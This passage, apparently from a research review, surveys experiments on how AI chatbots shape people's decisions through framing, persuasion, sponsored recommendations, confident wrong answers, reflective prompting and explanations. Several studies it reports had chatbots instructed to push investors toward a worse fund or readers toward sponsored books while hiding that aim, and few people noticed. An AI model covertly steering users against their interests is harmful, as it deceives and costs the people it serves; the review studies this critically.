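Real replies mix all three, and so do the replies tested in experiments. A chatbot told to sell something will choose the order and wording, give reasons, and sometimes make false claims. When such a chatbot changes people's choices, the result shows how much advice can change them, but not how much of the change came from nudging.

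### When the frame comes from the person asking

An assistant can also pick up a frame from the question. Someone nervous about the start-up may ask, "There's a 20% chance it closes, so should I take the job?", while someone excited about it may mention the 80% chance that it stays open.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested whether language models give the same advice when the same odds are stated as a gain or as the matching loss. They prepared 240 scenarios about health, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights, and set the chance of a good outcome in each at 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

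Switching between the gain and loss wordings changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases, with rates ranging from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini. Of these changes, 98% were into or out of "uncertain", and only 0.6% of all cases switched between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" on the gain version to "no" on the loss version. In a smaller follow-up with three of the models, the recommendation changed in about 37% of cases. All seven models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for the assistants people use now.

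Models also give different answers when asked the same question twice, but that explains only a small part of the result. In the follow-up, when the questions were conversational, repeating one word for word changed the recommendation in about 7% of comparisons, and changing the frame changed it in about 34%. Human raters who didn't know which frame had produced a reply also judged that replies to the loss frame made the action sound riskier and told the person more firmly what to do.

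A shift from "uncertain" to "no" could settle the matter for someone who wanted a second opinion, even if it looks minor. The assistant's advice may also reflect the mood of the person asking. The nervous person gets a more discouraging answer than the excited one, although their questions differ only in wording, and may take it as independent confirmation of their doubts.

Zhang and colleagues found that when the prompt stated the probabilities of both the good and the bad outcome, the rate of changed recommendations fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about what repetition alone produces. Telling the models to look past the framing only reduced the rate to 22.8%. An assistant could therefore restate the job question as "an 80% chance that it survives and a 20% chance that it closes" before answering. This makes the advice more consistent, which is useful, but doesn't ensure that it is correct.

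### A choice with a right answer

It is hard to tell whether advice about a job has helped or harmed someone, because the best choice depends on what they want. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by designing a choice in which one option was worse for every participant, whatever their attitude to risk.

Participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, which the researchers later converted into pounds. They first decided how much to invest each time, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented stock index. The first fund took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. The second took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value. If *x* is the amount invested each period, then:

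final value = (*x* − fee per payment) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

The growth term is the same for both funds, so only the fees matter. For someone investing 100 units, the first fund gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 and the second gives 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, each multiplied by the same growth. The second fund pays more whether the index rises or falls. For someone investing 45 units, the figures are 39.1 and 37.8, so the first fund always pays more. The two funds are equal at about 66.7 units, but people could invest only whole units, so one fund was strictly worse for each person. Economists call that fund "dominated".

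Some participants then chose alone, and others first chatted with an adviser. Greubel and colleagues randomly assigned each adviser to promote one of the two funds, which could be better or worse for that investor. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and received no instructions on how to persuade. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
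|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, neutral presentation | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The two versions differed by a line in the chatbot's instructions that investors couldn't see.

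The chatbot moved people considerably further than lay advisers did in both directions. Its lead over professionals was smaller and less certain, partly because only 200 investors talked to a professional. When both promoted the worse fund, the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot seems to have been about as persuasive as a professional, and perhaps somewhat more so.

Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation. Chatbots and human advisers mostly made the same points, chiefly about fees, and investors sent them similar numbers of messages. The two kinds of adviser differed most clearly in persuasiveness, which GPT-5 mini scored for each conversation without being told who the adviser was. Chatbots averaged 6.2 out of 9 and humans 4.7, and adjusting for this score removed most of the chatbots' advantage. This evidence is suggestive at best, since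 a model may give higher scores to text written the way models write.

Knowing something about funds did little to protect people from bad advice. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did so after a chatbot had promoted the worse fund. Greubel and colleagues point out that many in this group may have relied on a familiar rule, choosing the lower management fee, which was right for them. If so, they chose correctly without being able to defend their choice. The other investors, for whom the lower fee was the wrong choice, gained the most from good advice. Only 28.1% of them chose correctly alone, compared with 74.4% after the neutral chatbot had promoted the better fund.

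Promoting the worse fund goes beyond nudging. A chatbot may say nothing false when it emphasizes the fund's one low fee, but it makes a false claim when it tells the investor that this fund is the better choice for them. The model could evidently tell which fund was better, since it picked the right one in 99% of 1,000 test questions that asked only which was best. The loss of 29.3 points therefore shows what a company could do by instructing an assistant to act against its customers' interests. Without such instructions, the assistant would probably have helped most of them.

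### Paid recommendations and disclosure

Companies that run assistants may have a reason to favour some answers. Swissinfo reports that OpenAI has promised to label ads in ChatGPT, keep them separate from the rest of its responses, and not let advertising affect the quality of those responses. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens without that separation. They randomly marked a fifth of the titles in a real catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to pick a book from it to keep.

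In a study by Salvi and colleagues, people would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time by chance. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one. With a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not significantly more than with the search page. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. In this setting, order did little by itself, and most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about the books. Results did not differ significantly between the five models used.

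Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuading chatbot noticed any bias, and only 14.6% noticed when the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its aim. The chatbot was less effective when told to hide its aim, but 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots, one of which inserted undisclosed ads that matched the conversation. Even a simple request can hint at who the user is. For example, someone who asks for quick weeknight recipes may be a working parent.

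The harm to the book buyers was probably small. The researchers had chosen the sponsored titles at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. People were also about as likely to keep their book instead of taking a dollar whichever version they had used. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuading chatbot. Someone steered into the worse fund loses money whatever the market does, so the same amount of steering can do far more harm with funds than with books.

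Telling people about the interest behind the advice is an obvious safeguard, but the results are mixed. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored", yet 55.5% still chose one, not a significant drop from 61.2%. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose. As the table shows, they followed its advice as readily as people with the neutral chatbot. However, nobody told them which fund earned the bonus, so they had reason to be suspicious but could not tell which recommendation to discount.

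A more specific disclosure worked better when the subject was politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, and measured support for the policy before and after on a 100-point scale. Without any disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated made no practical difference, unsurprisingly, since nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a chatbot. A third group saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and its orders to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points.

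The political disclosure gave people a specific reason for doubt, which may explain why it halved the effect while the bank's disclosure did not, though the "Sponsored" labels were also specific, identifying which books the chatbot was promoting. Perhaps people mind being sold a novel less than being talked into a policy. The political disclosure also revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its goal, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could not separate the effect of that detail from the effect of the rest. People given all this information still moved half as much as those given none.

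### How often people accept wrong answers

An assistant can also steer people by accident when it makes a mistake but sounds sure. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from handing over a defined task while still thinking about the problem, as people do when they use a calculator.

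Shaw and Nave's three experiments used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an intuitive wrong answer. The best-known puzzle in the original test concerns a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together, with the bat costing $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly set it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the intuitive wrong one to others, always with a short, confident explanation.

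In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on about half the puzzles. When they did, they accepted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong, so they showed some ability to tell good answers from bad, but not much. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

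The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones that come to mind first, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so some of those who "accepted" a wrong answer must have already thought of it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice and had no time limit solved 80.0% of the puzzles when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. They had chosen to rely on it, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

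Accepting the answers may have been reasonable, since an assistant that is usually right saves effort and, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge, deferring to a better source can be the best policy. In the third experiment, they paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among those who received neither payment nor feedback. So people can check more carefully when they have a reason to and can see the mistakes, but even these participants accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Someone choosing between two jobs has a reason to check, but may wait years to find out whether the advice was good.

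Confident answers may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports such an effect even when the advice is wrong and people are paid to be accurate.

### When advice changes little

Other experiments found much smaller effects, or none. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to divide £97 between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that one of these decisions would be picked at random and carried out. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Neither the AI nor the human advisers had instructions to favour giving or keeping the money.

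People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of a few pounds.

The chatbot's suggestions may explain why people's decisions changed so little. When advisers named an amount, the average was £36.70 for the chatbot and £35.90 for humans. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions were much closer to what people already had in mind, and it affirmed the person's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. The amount people stated before the chat strongly predicted what they finally gave.

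*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had most of the 2,302 British participants talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those people said they had followed its advice, and more than 60% said so even when the advice concerned something consequential or hard to reverse.

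This is less striking given that 59.5% of the comparison group, who had talked to the chatbot about their hobbies, also said they had followed its advice. The difference of about 16 points is a better estimate of what a conversation about a personal problem adds, though it relies on self-reports. Giving the model details about the person raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

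Following the advice brought no lasting benefit that the trial could detect. Well-being dipped for a time after the conversation about a personal problem, and by the follow-up it was no different from that of the group that had chatted about hobbies. The advice may still have been good, since a single conversation about a career might lead to a sensible application without making someone noticeably happier three weeks later. But the result means that a developer can't treat the number of people who follow an assistant's advice as evidence that the advice is good for them.

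### Why the results differ

How a reply steers a decision depends partly on whether the assistant favors one option. Greubel and colleagues compared people whose chatbots pushed them in opposite directions. Averaging those two groups with the neutral-chatbot group would put the share who chose the better fund at about 61%, close to the 63.7% who chose it without advice. The advice would then seem to have had almost no effect, even though it changed a great many choices. In the donation experiment, pushes toward giving and toward keeping could also have canceled out, but probably not on a large scale, because most people ended up near the amount they had started with.

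The decisions also differed in how much people already knew about what they wanted. Nobody had a view about the two invented funds before the experiment, and comparing them took arithmetic that many people would rather leave to someone else. The puzzles were similar. People deciding how to divide £97 with a charity could consult their own values and didn't need to calculate anything. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr deliberately picked political issues on which an earlier study had found people relatively easy to persuade, though people's values might be expected to make their political opinions resistant to a chatbot too.

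How researchers measure an effect also matters. If the donation experiment had only asked people how convincing the advice was, the chatbot would have looked successful. The trial of personal advice relied on people's own reports, which produced a high figure even for conversations about hobbies. The fund and book experiments recorded actual choices with something at stake, so they are better evidence that a reply can change what people do, although the sums were small.

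An assistant's influence also varies with the model and the conversation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The results varied considerably between studies, and most of that variation was explained by the model, the subject and whether people could reply to the persuader. This finding is tentative because it rests on only 12 estimates. The newest model in the data was Claude 3.7, and the average is weak evidence about a current assistant whose developer has told it what to promote.

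The person with two job offers could resemble either the investors or the donors. If they have never worked at a start-up and can't judge its chance of survival, they depend on the assistant much as the investors did, and a confident recommendation may well decide which job they take. If they already want the start-up job and are looking for reassurance, the assistant will probably agree with them, and they will take the job they would have taken anyway.

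## What changes when the assistant prompts thought instead of giving an answer?

The assistant could ask the person with two job offers what they would most regret giving up, or point out that they haven't mentioned the commute, without recommending either job. This looks more like boosting than a recommendation does, because the person has to do the reasoning. But a question only helps people who can answer it, and thinking carefully about one decision may not improve the next one. In the largest of the experiments described here, an assistant that gave answers reduced three common biases, while one that asked questions did not significantly reduce any of them. More specific prompts, such as a warning at a critical point in a chess game or an explanation aimed at a likely mistake, have done better.

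### Answers and questions compared

That experiment comes from the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy that began as a government "nudge unit". BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the UK and the US, who answered a series of questions online in August 2025. BIT assigned them at random to four groups:

- The first group had no assistant.
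- The second could open a chat with "Pip", an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not have to.
- The third had to send Pip at least one message before answering each question.
- The fourth also had to send a message, but BIT had instructed Pip to prompt reflection and not to give answers.

For the second and third groups, Pip was allowed to help fully and offer its best guess. For the fourth, it was told to focus on "how to think, not what to think". It asked open questions, such as what the person was assuming or how the problem would look from someone else's point of view, and it could name common decision-making traps.

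Four of the problems tested well-known biases, and a fifth was a moral dilemma. Each came in two versions, and the gap between people's answers to the two versions measured bias. The table gives these gaps, rounded and partly calculated from BIT's regression estimates. A dagger marks a gap that differed significantly from the one in the group without an assistant.

| Problem | No assistant | Optional | Required | Reflective |
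|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs (percentage points) | 29 | 23 | 16† | 24 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points) | 32 | 26 | 10† | 25 |
| Anchoring (births per day) | 24,000 | 10,000† | 2,000† | 20,000 |
| Decoy (percentage points) | 10 | 18† | 30† | 17 |
| Moral dilemma (percentage points) | 71 | 66 | 67 | 56† |

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and cannot get back. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club's annual meeting, and that the local library then offered a better room for free. Half had paid the hotel a non-refundable £300, and the other half had paid a £30 deposit and would owe £270 on the day. The library is the better choice either way, but among participants without an assistant, the share who stayed with the hotel was 29 percentage points higher for those who had paid in full.

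Some of that gap may not be bias, because switching to the library saves £270 in one version and nothing in the other. Pip's advice still helped people choose the better room. Among those who had paid in full, about 52% kept the hotel without an assistant, compared with about 32% of those who had to consult Pip. With the reflective version of Pip, about 53% kept the hotel, so its questions made practically no difference.

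Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by how good it was when made. In this problem, a taxi driver had two routes to the airport. Drivers arrived late 15% of the time on the motorway and 11% on a route through an industrial area. Everyone read that they had taken the industrial route. Half then read that the passenger caught the flight, and half that a truck held them up and the passenger missed it. The odds for the next trip were the same in both cases, but without an assistant, the share who would switch to the motorway was 32 percentage points higher after the missed flight. Requiring people to use Pip cut the gap to 10 points.

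In the anchoring problem, people first said whether the number of babies born in the United States each day was above or below a random figure, either 100 or 50,000. They then estimated the number, which is about 9,900. Without an assistant, the median estimate was about 24,000 higher with the 50,000 anchor than with the 100 anchor. When people were required to use the assistant, the difference was only 2,000.

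Pip probably achieved this by supplying a figure close to the right one. Among people who saw the anchor of 100, the median estimate was about 590 without an assistant, 8,800 with required use, and about 300 with the reflective version. The reflective version asked questions about assumptions and perspectives, which can't supply a number that the person doesn't know.

### When the answers made things worse

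Required use of the assistant increased the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Everyone could choose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included print and online access. Half also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same price as the combined one.

BIT found that adding the decoy lowered the share of people choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 points in the group without an assistant and by about 30 points in the group required to use one. In the group without an assistant, the share choosing print and online together did not rise, so this was not the classic decoy effect.

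BIT found a likely cause when it tried out the assistant, Pip. Without the decoy, Pip warned that the expensive subscription might be a price anchor, which made the cheap one look sensible. With the decoy, Pip correctly identified it and explained that it pushes people toward the combined subscription, but still recommended that subscription as the most logical choice.

Reflective prompting had a significant effect only on the moral dilemma, a pair of "trolley problems" in which one death would save five people. Denise can switch a runaway train to a track where it will kill one person, while Frank can stop the train by shoving a man off a bridge. People approve of the switch much more often than the shove. The gap in approval was about 71 points without an assistant and 56 with the reflective version. BIT suggests that the questions led people to notice what the two cases have in common.

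Greater consistency may not be an improvement. BIT estimates that it came from more people approving of the shove, roughly 27% compared with 14%. Many philosophers think the two cases differ, because Frank would be using the man as a means of stopping the train. BIT also describes the comparison in two ways: in one place it covers people who judged Denise and then Frank, but in the regression table it seems to compare people who saw different dilemmas first. If the second description is right, people had not yet seen both cases when they gave the answers BIT compared, so BIT's explanation would not work.

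Reflective prompting may have had an effect on the other problems that was too small for the experiment to detect. The estimated gaps for sunk costs and outcome bias were 6 and 7 points smaller than without an assistant. Direct answers still had a considerably larger effect. People had to send the reflective assistant only one message, and they didn't have to answer the question it sent back. Many of those questions could also have applied to almost any decision. For example, asking the taxi driver what a successful outcome would look like doesn't help them notice that 11% is less than 15%.

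### With the assistant removed

BIT then gave everyone two new problems without the assistant. One was a choice between gym memberships, with a decoy for half the participants. The other concerned a film with terrible reviews, for which half the participants had already bought a non-refundable ticket. Neither the decoy effect nor the sunk-cost effect differed significantly in size between the four groups.

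The most important result for boosting is that people who had just read why the hotel fee shouldn't affect their choice were no better at ignoring the price of a cinema ticket, although the two problems have the same structure. The required assistant's help with sunk costs therefore looks like a nudge or a short-term boost under the reversibility criterion. The reflective version, which was meant to exercise people's own judgement, left no detectable skill either. There was also no sign that a few minutes with an assistant made people's reasoning worse. This doesn't show whether longer use would, but other experiments have looked for losses in unaided performance.

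This was a weak test of either kind of change. People had discussed sunk costs with Pip once, perhaps in a single message, and nobody had told them another such problem was coming. The follow-up was immediate, so it could not show whether anything would fade or develop over time. The decoy problem was a particularly poor test of learning because Pip's advice about decoys had been confused.

Dropout complicates all of BIT's comparisons. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, and the median time to finish rose from about six minutes without an assistant to almost ten in the two groups that had to use it. Among people who started, the completion rate was 94% without an assistant, 83% with the optional one, 70% with the required one and 65% with the reflective one. People who finished were younger, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income than those who dropped out.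 They may also have been more patient or more interested in puzzles, which could affect how they answered.

The groups that finished were similar on the characteristics BIT had recorded, which is somewhat reassuring. But when BIT made worst-case assumptions about the people who left, it found that some effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The reductions in outcome bias and anchoring are large enough that dropout seems unlikely to explain them completely, but their exact size is uncertain.

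BIT's sample figures also contain errors. The four group sizes add up to 3,856, which is 63 more than the stated total. BIT reports 1,081 people in the optional group after removing its fastest 5%, but only 1,072 people in that group had finished. A figure of 1,018 would fix both errors, so someone probably swapped two digits. BIT also reports that 54.4% of participants were from the United States, though no group had more than 52%. These errors probably don't change the main findings, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

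### A warning in a chess game

Chess allows a more precise test of prompting, because a computer can judge the quality of every move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 players from 55 countries, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with official master titles. The players competed in full games. In some games, an AI tool showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments as important and left the player to find the move. They played the remaining games without help.

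Seeing the best move improved the immediate move most, but those players then made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." The warning improved the immediate move less, but players also did better in the moves after it. Both kinds of help were better overall than none. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, the researchers' account of these results in INSEAD Knowledge, gives no figures for the size of the later effects, so it is hard to say how much the extra mistakes hurt the players.

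A warning gave expert players over 70% of the benefit they got from seeing the move. Less experienced players gained less from warnings and often needed more explicit help. A warning signals when to look for a move, but players still have to find it themselves. Masters can search a large store of patterns, while a beginner can study the position for five minutes and still miss the move. Something similar may have happened with BIT's reflective assistant, whose questions about births were of little use to people who had no idea of the number.

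The article's title suggests the warning is a "nudge". The researchers use the more neutral "attention signal" in the title of their working paper (cited in RealKM's *What form should AI-driven advice take?*, 2026). The warning does resemble an educative nudge, but it favours no particular move and works only if the player then calculates. Its purpose is also obvious, and the player can ignore it. It is closer to a short-term boost, since players depend on the tool to find the critical moments. A long-term boost would teach them to recognise those moments themselves.

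Poulidis and colleagues attribute the weaker play after a revealed move, which they call the "uncharted waters" effect, mainly to reduced effort. The name also fits another explanation. A chess engine chooses the best move on the assumption that perfect moves will follow. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) that people may be unable to play those moves. A player who copies a brilliant move could end up in a stronger position that is too difficult for them, and would then make more mistakes however hard they tried.

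The player who "got lazy" is evidence for the first explanation, but both could be true, and they call for different remedies. If the problem is effort, the tool should hold back the move. If the problem is difficulty, it can still recommend a move, as long as this player can follow it up. Narayanan and colleagues propose the second approach and have tested it in simulated games. The same concern applies to ordinary advice, since the best negotiating strategy for someone with two job offers may be one they would abandon as soon as the employer pushed back.

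The chess experiment measured performance after the help only over the rest of the same game. A player who thinks harder for several moves after a warning has not necessarily become a better player. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a later 12-week trial by three of the same researchers. Chess students who received only automatic tips improved by 64%, compared with 30% for those who could also ask for the best move at any time. Because both groups received the tips, the trial shows how much less students improved with the extra help, but cannot show how much anyone gained from warnings.

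### Starting from the person's own reasoning

An assistant can both ask questions and give advice. *Thinking Assistants* (2023) compared four kinds of chatbot in a laboratory study with 80 people. One asked questions informed by expert knowledge and also gave advice, one only asked questions, one only gave advice, and one did neither. The chatbot that did both was best at guiding people through important decisions. The paper therefore recommends that an assistant ask first and advise once it understands the person's situation.

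This may help explain why BIT's reflective assistant had so little effect, since its instructions never let it move on to an answer. But the tasks were very different. Choosing a career depends on goals that only the person knows, which questions can bring out, whereas BIT's bias problems contained nearly everything needed to solve them. The researchers also built an assistant for academic careers, and over 223 conversations people responded positively to about 65% of its replies. Both findings concern people who still had the assistant, so neither shows whether they planned better once they no longer had it.

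In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that contributed only after people had explained their reasoning. The 21 participants, most of whom had invested before, chose from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform for an imaginary cautious 40-year-old. After a first round on their own, they revised the portfolio twice, once with each of two assistants based on GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell when the participant pressed a button. ExtendAI required participants to write a plan with reasons, then inserted its comments into their text in bold. It commented on matters such as risk and overlap between funds, and was instructed to avoid recommending specific funds.

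People spent about 17 minutes on the round with ExtendAI and 9 on the one with RecommendAI. Nearly all of the extra time went into writing the plan. Their ExtendAI portfolios were spread over slightly more countries, but their RecommendAI portfolios were slightly better balanced across sectors of the economy. Before they knew how their investments had done, 86% were confident in the decisions they had made with RecommendAI, compared with 67% for ExtendAI. After they saw the results, 43% were satisfied with their RecommendAI decisions and 67% with their ExtendAI decisions.

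These differences are only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and Reicherts and colleagues deliberately ran no significance tests. The results suggest a drawback to building on what people already think. About two-thirds of participants said RecommendAI gave them new insights, compared with about half for ExtendAI. An assistant that comments on a plan may never raise options the plan leaves out, just as an assistant can adopt a nervous user's framing of a question. Participants were evenly split over which assistant they preferred.

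The only round without an assistant came first, so the experiment couldn't show whether people learned anything from writing out their reasons. A fourth round without the assistant would have given some evidence. ExtendAI may have improved people's reasoning during the 17 minutes they spent with it, but we don't know whether any improvement lasted.

### Explaining the likely mistake

Assistants that do recommend something usually explain why, and a good explanation could teach the person something they can use again. Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed sorting explanations by whether they are closer to nudges or boosts. Franklin put "local" explanations, which give the factors behind a single recommendation, on the nudge side, along with explanations that refer to familiar concepts. The boost side included "global" explanations, which describe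 the factors that affect the system's output across all cases, and counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different input would have changed the result.

A doctor who uses AI to look for pneumonia on X-rays might learn from a local explanation that a shadow in one lung led to today's diagnosis. A global explanation would cover which features matter in general, which the doctor could apply to the next patient. Franklin offered this as a theory and suggested testing it by having doctors read X-rays without the AI two weeks later.

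Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test, though without the two-week gap, in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. They suspected that ordinary explanations teach people little because they justify the AI's choice without mentioning the one the person had in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the two choices, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows what the AI would recommend if the facts of the case were different.

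The researchers analysed the answers of 628 American adults who had to pick the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. For Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, the AI recommended pilates. Its ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its moderate intensity and that people can do it indoors in a group. In its contrastive explanation, the AI said that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, and that this may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility.

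Buçinca and colleagues found the popular wrong answer by training a simple model on choices that other people had made without help. In another version, participants chose first, and the explanation compared the AI's choice with theirs. Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 practice tasks with or without the AI, then five more alone. The results below adjust for how well people did on the first five tasks.

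| Help during practice | Correct during practice | Correct afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 57% | 43% |

During practice with the AI, all three kinds of explanation led to about the same accuracy. Once the AI was gone, people who had seen the contrast with a predicted mistake did significantly better than those who had seen ordinary explanations. The lead was 8 percentage points, which is less than half a question out of five. That gain is small, but it came from changing a few sentences in each explanation.

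Both the ordinary and the contrastive explanations concerned one case at a time, so both would be closer to nudges under Franklin's scheme. Yet the contrastive explanations taught people something they could use on new cases. How well an explanation teaches may depend less on whether it is local or global than on whether it addresses what the person gets wrong. The evidence for this is incomplete, because contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise also led to a score of 41%, and the advantage of using the predicted mistake instead was only borderline significant. Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise usually had some merit, which made it a reasonable comparison.

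Using the person's actual answer worked no better than predicting their mistake, although it should have given the best contrast. People also felt less competent and less free when the AI criticised a choice they had already made. A designer who wants people to learn may therefore not need to make them commit to an answer first.

Buçinca and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20% or kept picking the same exercise, but they describe applying this rule only to the groups with AI. Removing the weakest people from only those groups may have exaggerated how much more people learned with AI than without it. This is less of a problem for the comparison between contrastive and ordinary explanations, since the rule applied to both of those groups. Participants did the final tasks straight after practice, so the experiment does not show whether the gains lasted.

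Contrastive explanations also protected people from bad advice no better than ordinary ones. The AI's recommendation was wrong on four of the 14 practice tasks, and people followed it about 58% of the time with either kind of explanation. The experiment made bad advice hard to resist, because whenever the AI was wrong, the choice contrasted with its recommendation was wrong too. Still, an explanation can improve someone's judgement on later problems while leading them to make a mistake on the current one.

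An assistant could use the same method to answer the question about mammograms. Many people probably take a "20% reduction" in deaths to mean that screening saves 20 women in every 100. The assistant could correct that reading before it gives the absolute risks. This adds only a sentence to the short-term boost and shows the person how they might misread the next percentage. No one has tested whether it would work as well in a conversation about health as it did with exercises.

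People's own impressions would not show whether prompting them to think had worked. Among participants who used the AI in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, how much they learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, and those who learned more enjoyed the task very slightly less.

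## What does relying on an assistant do to a person's unaided reasoning?

In several experiments, people who practised fractions, school mathematics or programming with an assistant later did worse on their own than people who had practised without one. The evidence is stronger for skills people are still learning than for skills they already have. There is very little evidence on the kind of advice people ask for in everyday life.

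### How help can leave someone worse off

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for making a mental task easier with something outside one's head, such as a written note, a calculator or a search engine. Offloading saves effort, but it also removes practice. Each time the doctor in the sepsis problem turns percentages into counts of patients, the conversion gets a little easier. If an assistant supplies "8 of every 17" whenever the doctor asks, the doctor gets the right figure without doing the conversion. A doctor who never learned the method won't learn it this way, and one who did may gradually forget it.

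Relying on a tool often does no harm, since few people who own a calculator need to be good at long division. The risk is greater with what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender. For example, a student who pastes a word problem into a chatbot and copies out the answer gets no practice in calculation or reasoning.

Losing practice can lead to erosion, meaning that a person ends up performing worse unaided than if they had never used the assistant. Suppose someone can solve 50% of problems of some type, and a month of unaided practice would raise that to 70%. Instead, they spend the month using an assistant and then lose access to it. If they now solve 80% alone, the assistant has boosted them, but if they solve 60%, their skill has eroded by this definition, even though they are better than when they started.

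The reversibility criterion would not detect this, because it compares people with how they were before. The person at 60% would count as boosted. Someone who ended the month back at 50% would seem to have been merely nudged, although they had missed everything a month of practice would have taught them. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff devised the criterion for interventions such as pension defaults, which replace very little practice. An assistant can replace a great deal of it, so researchers need a comparison group that did the same work without the assistant in order to detect erosion.

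### Fractions without the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with such a group. In the first, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems online. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

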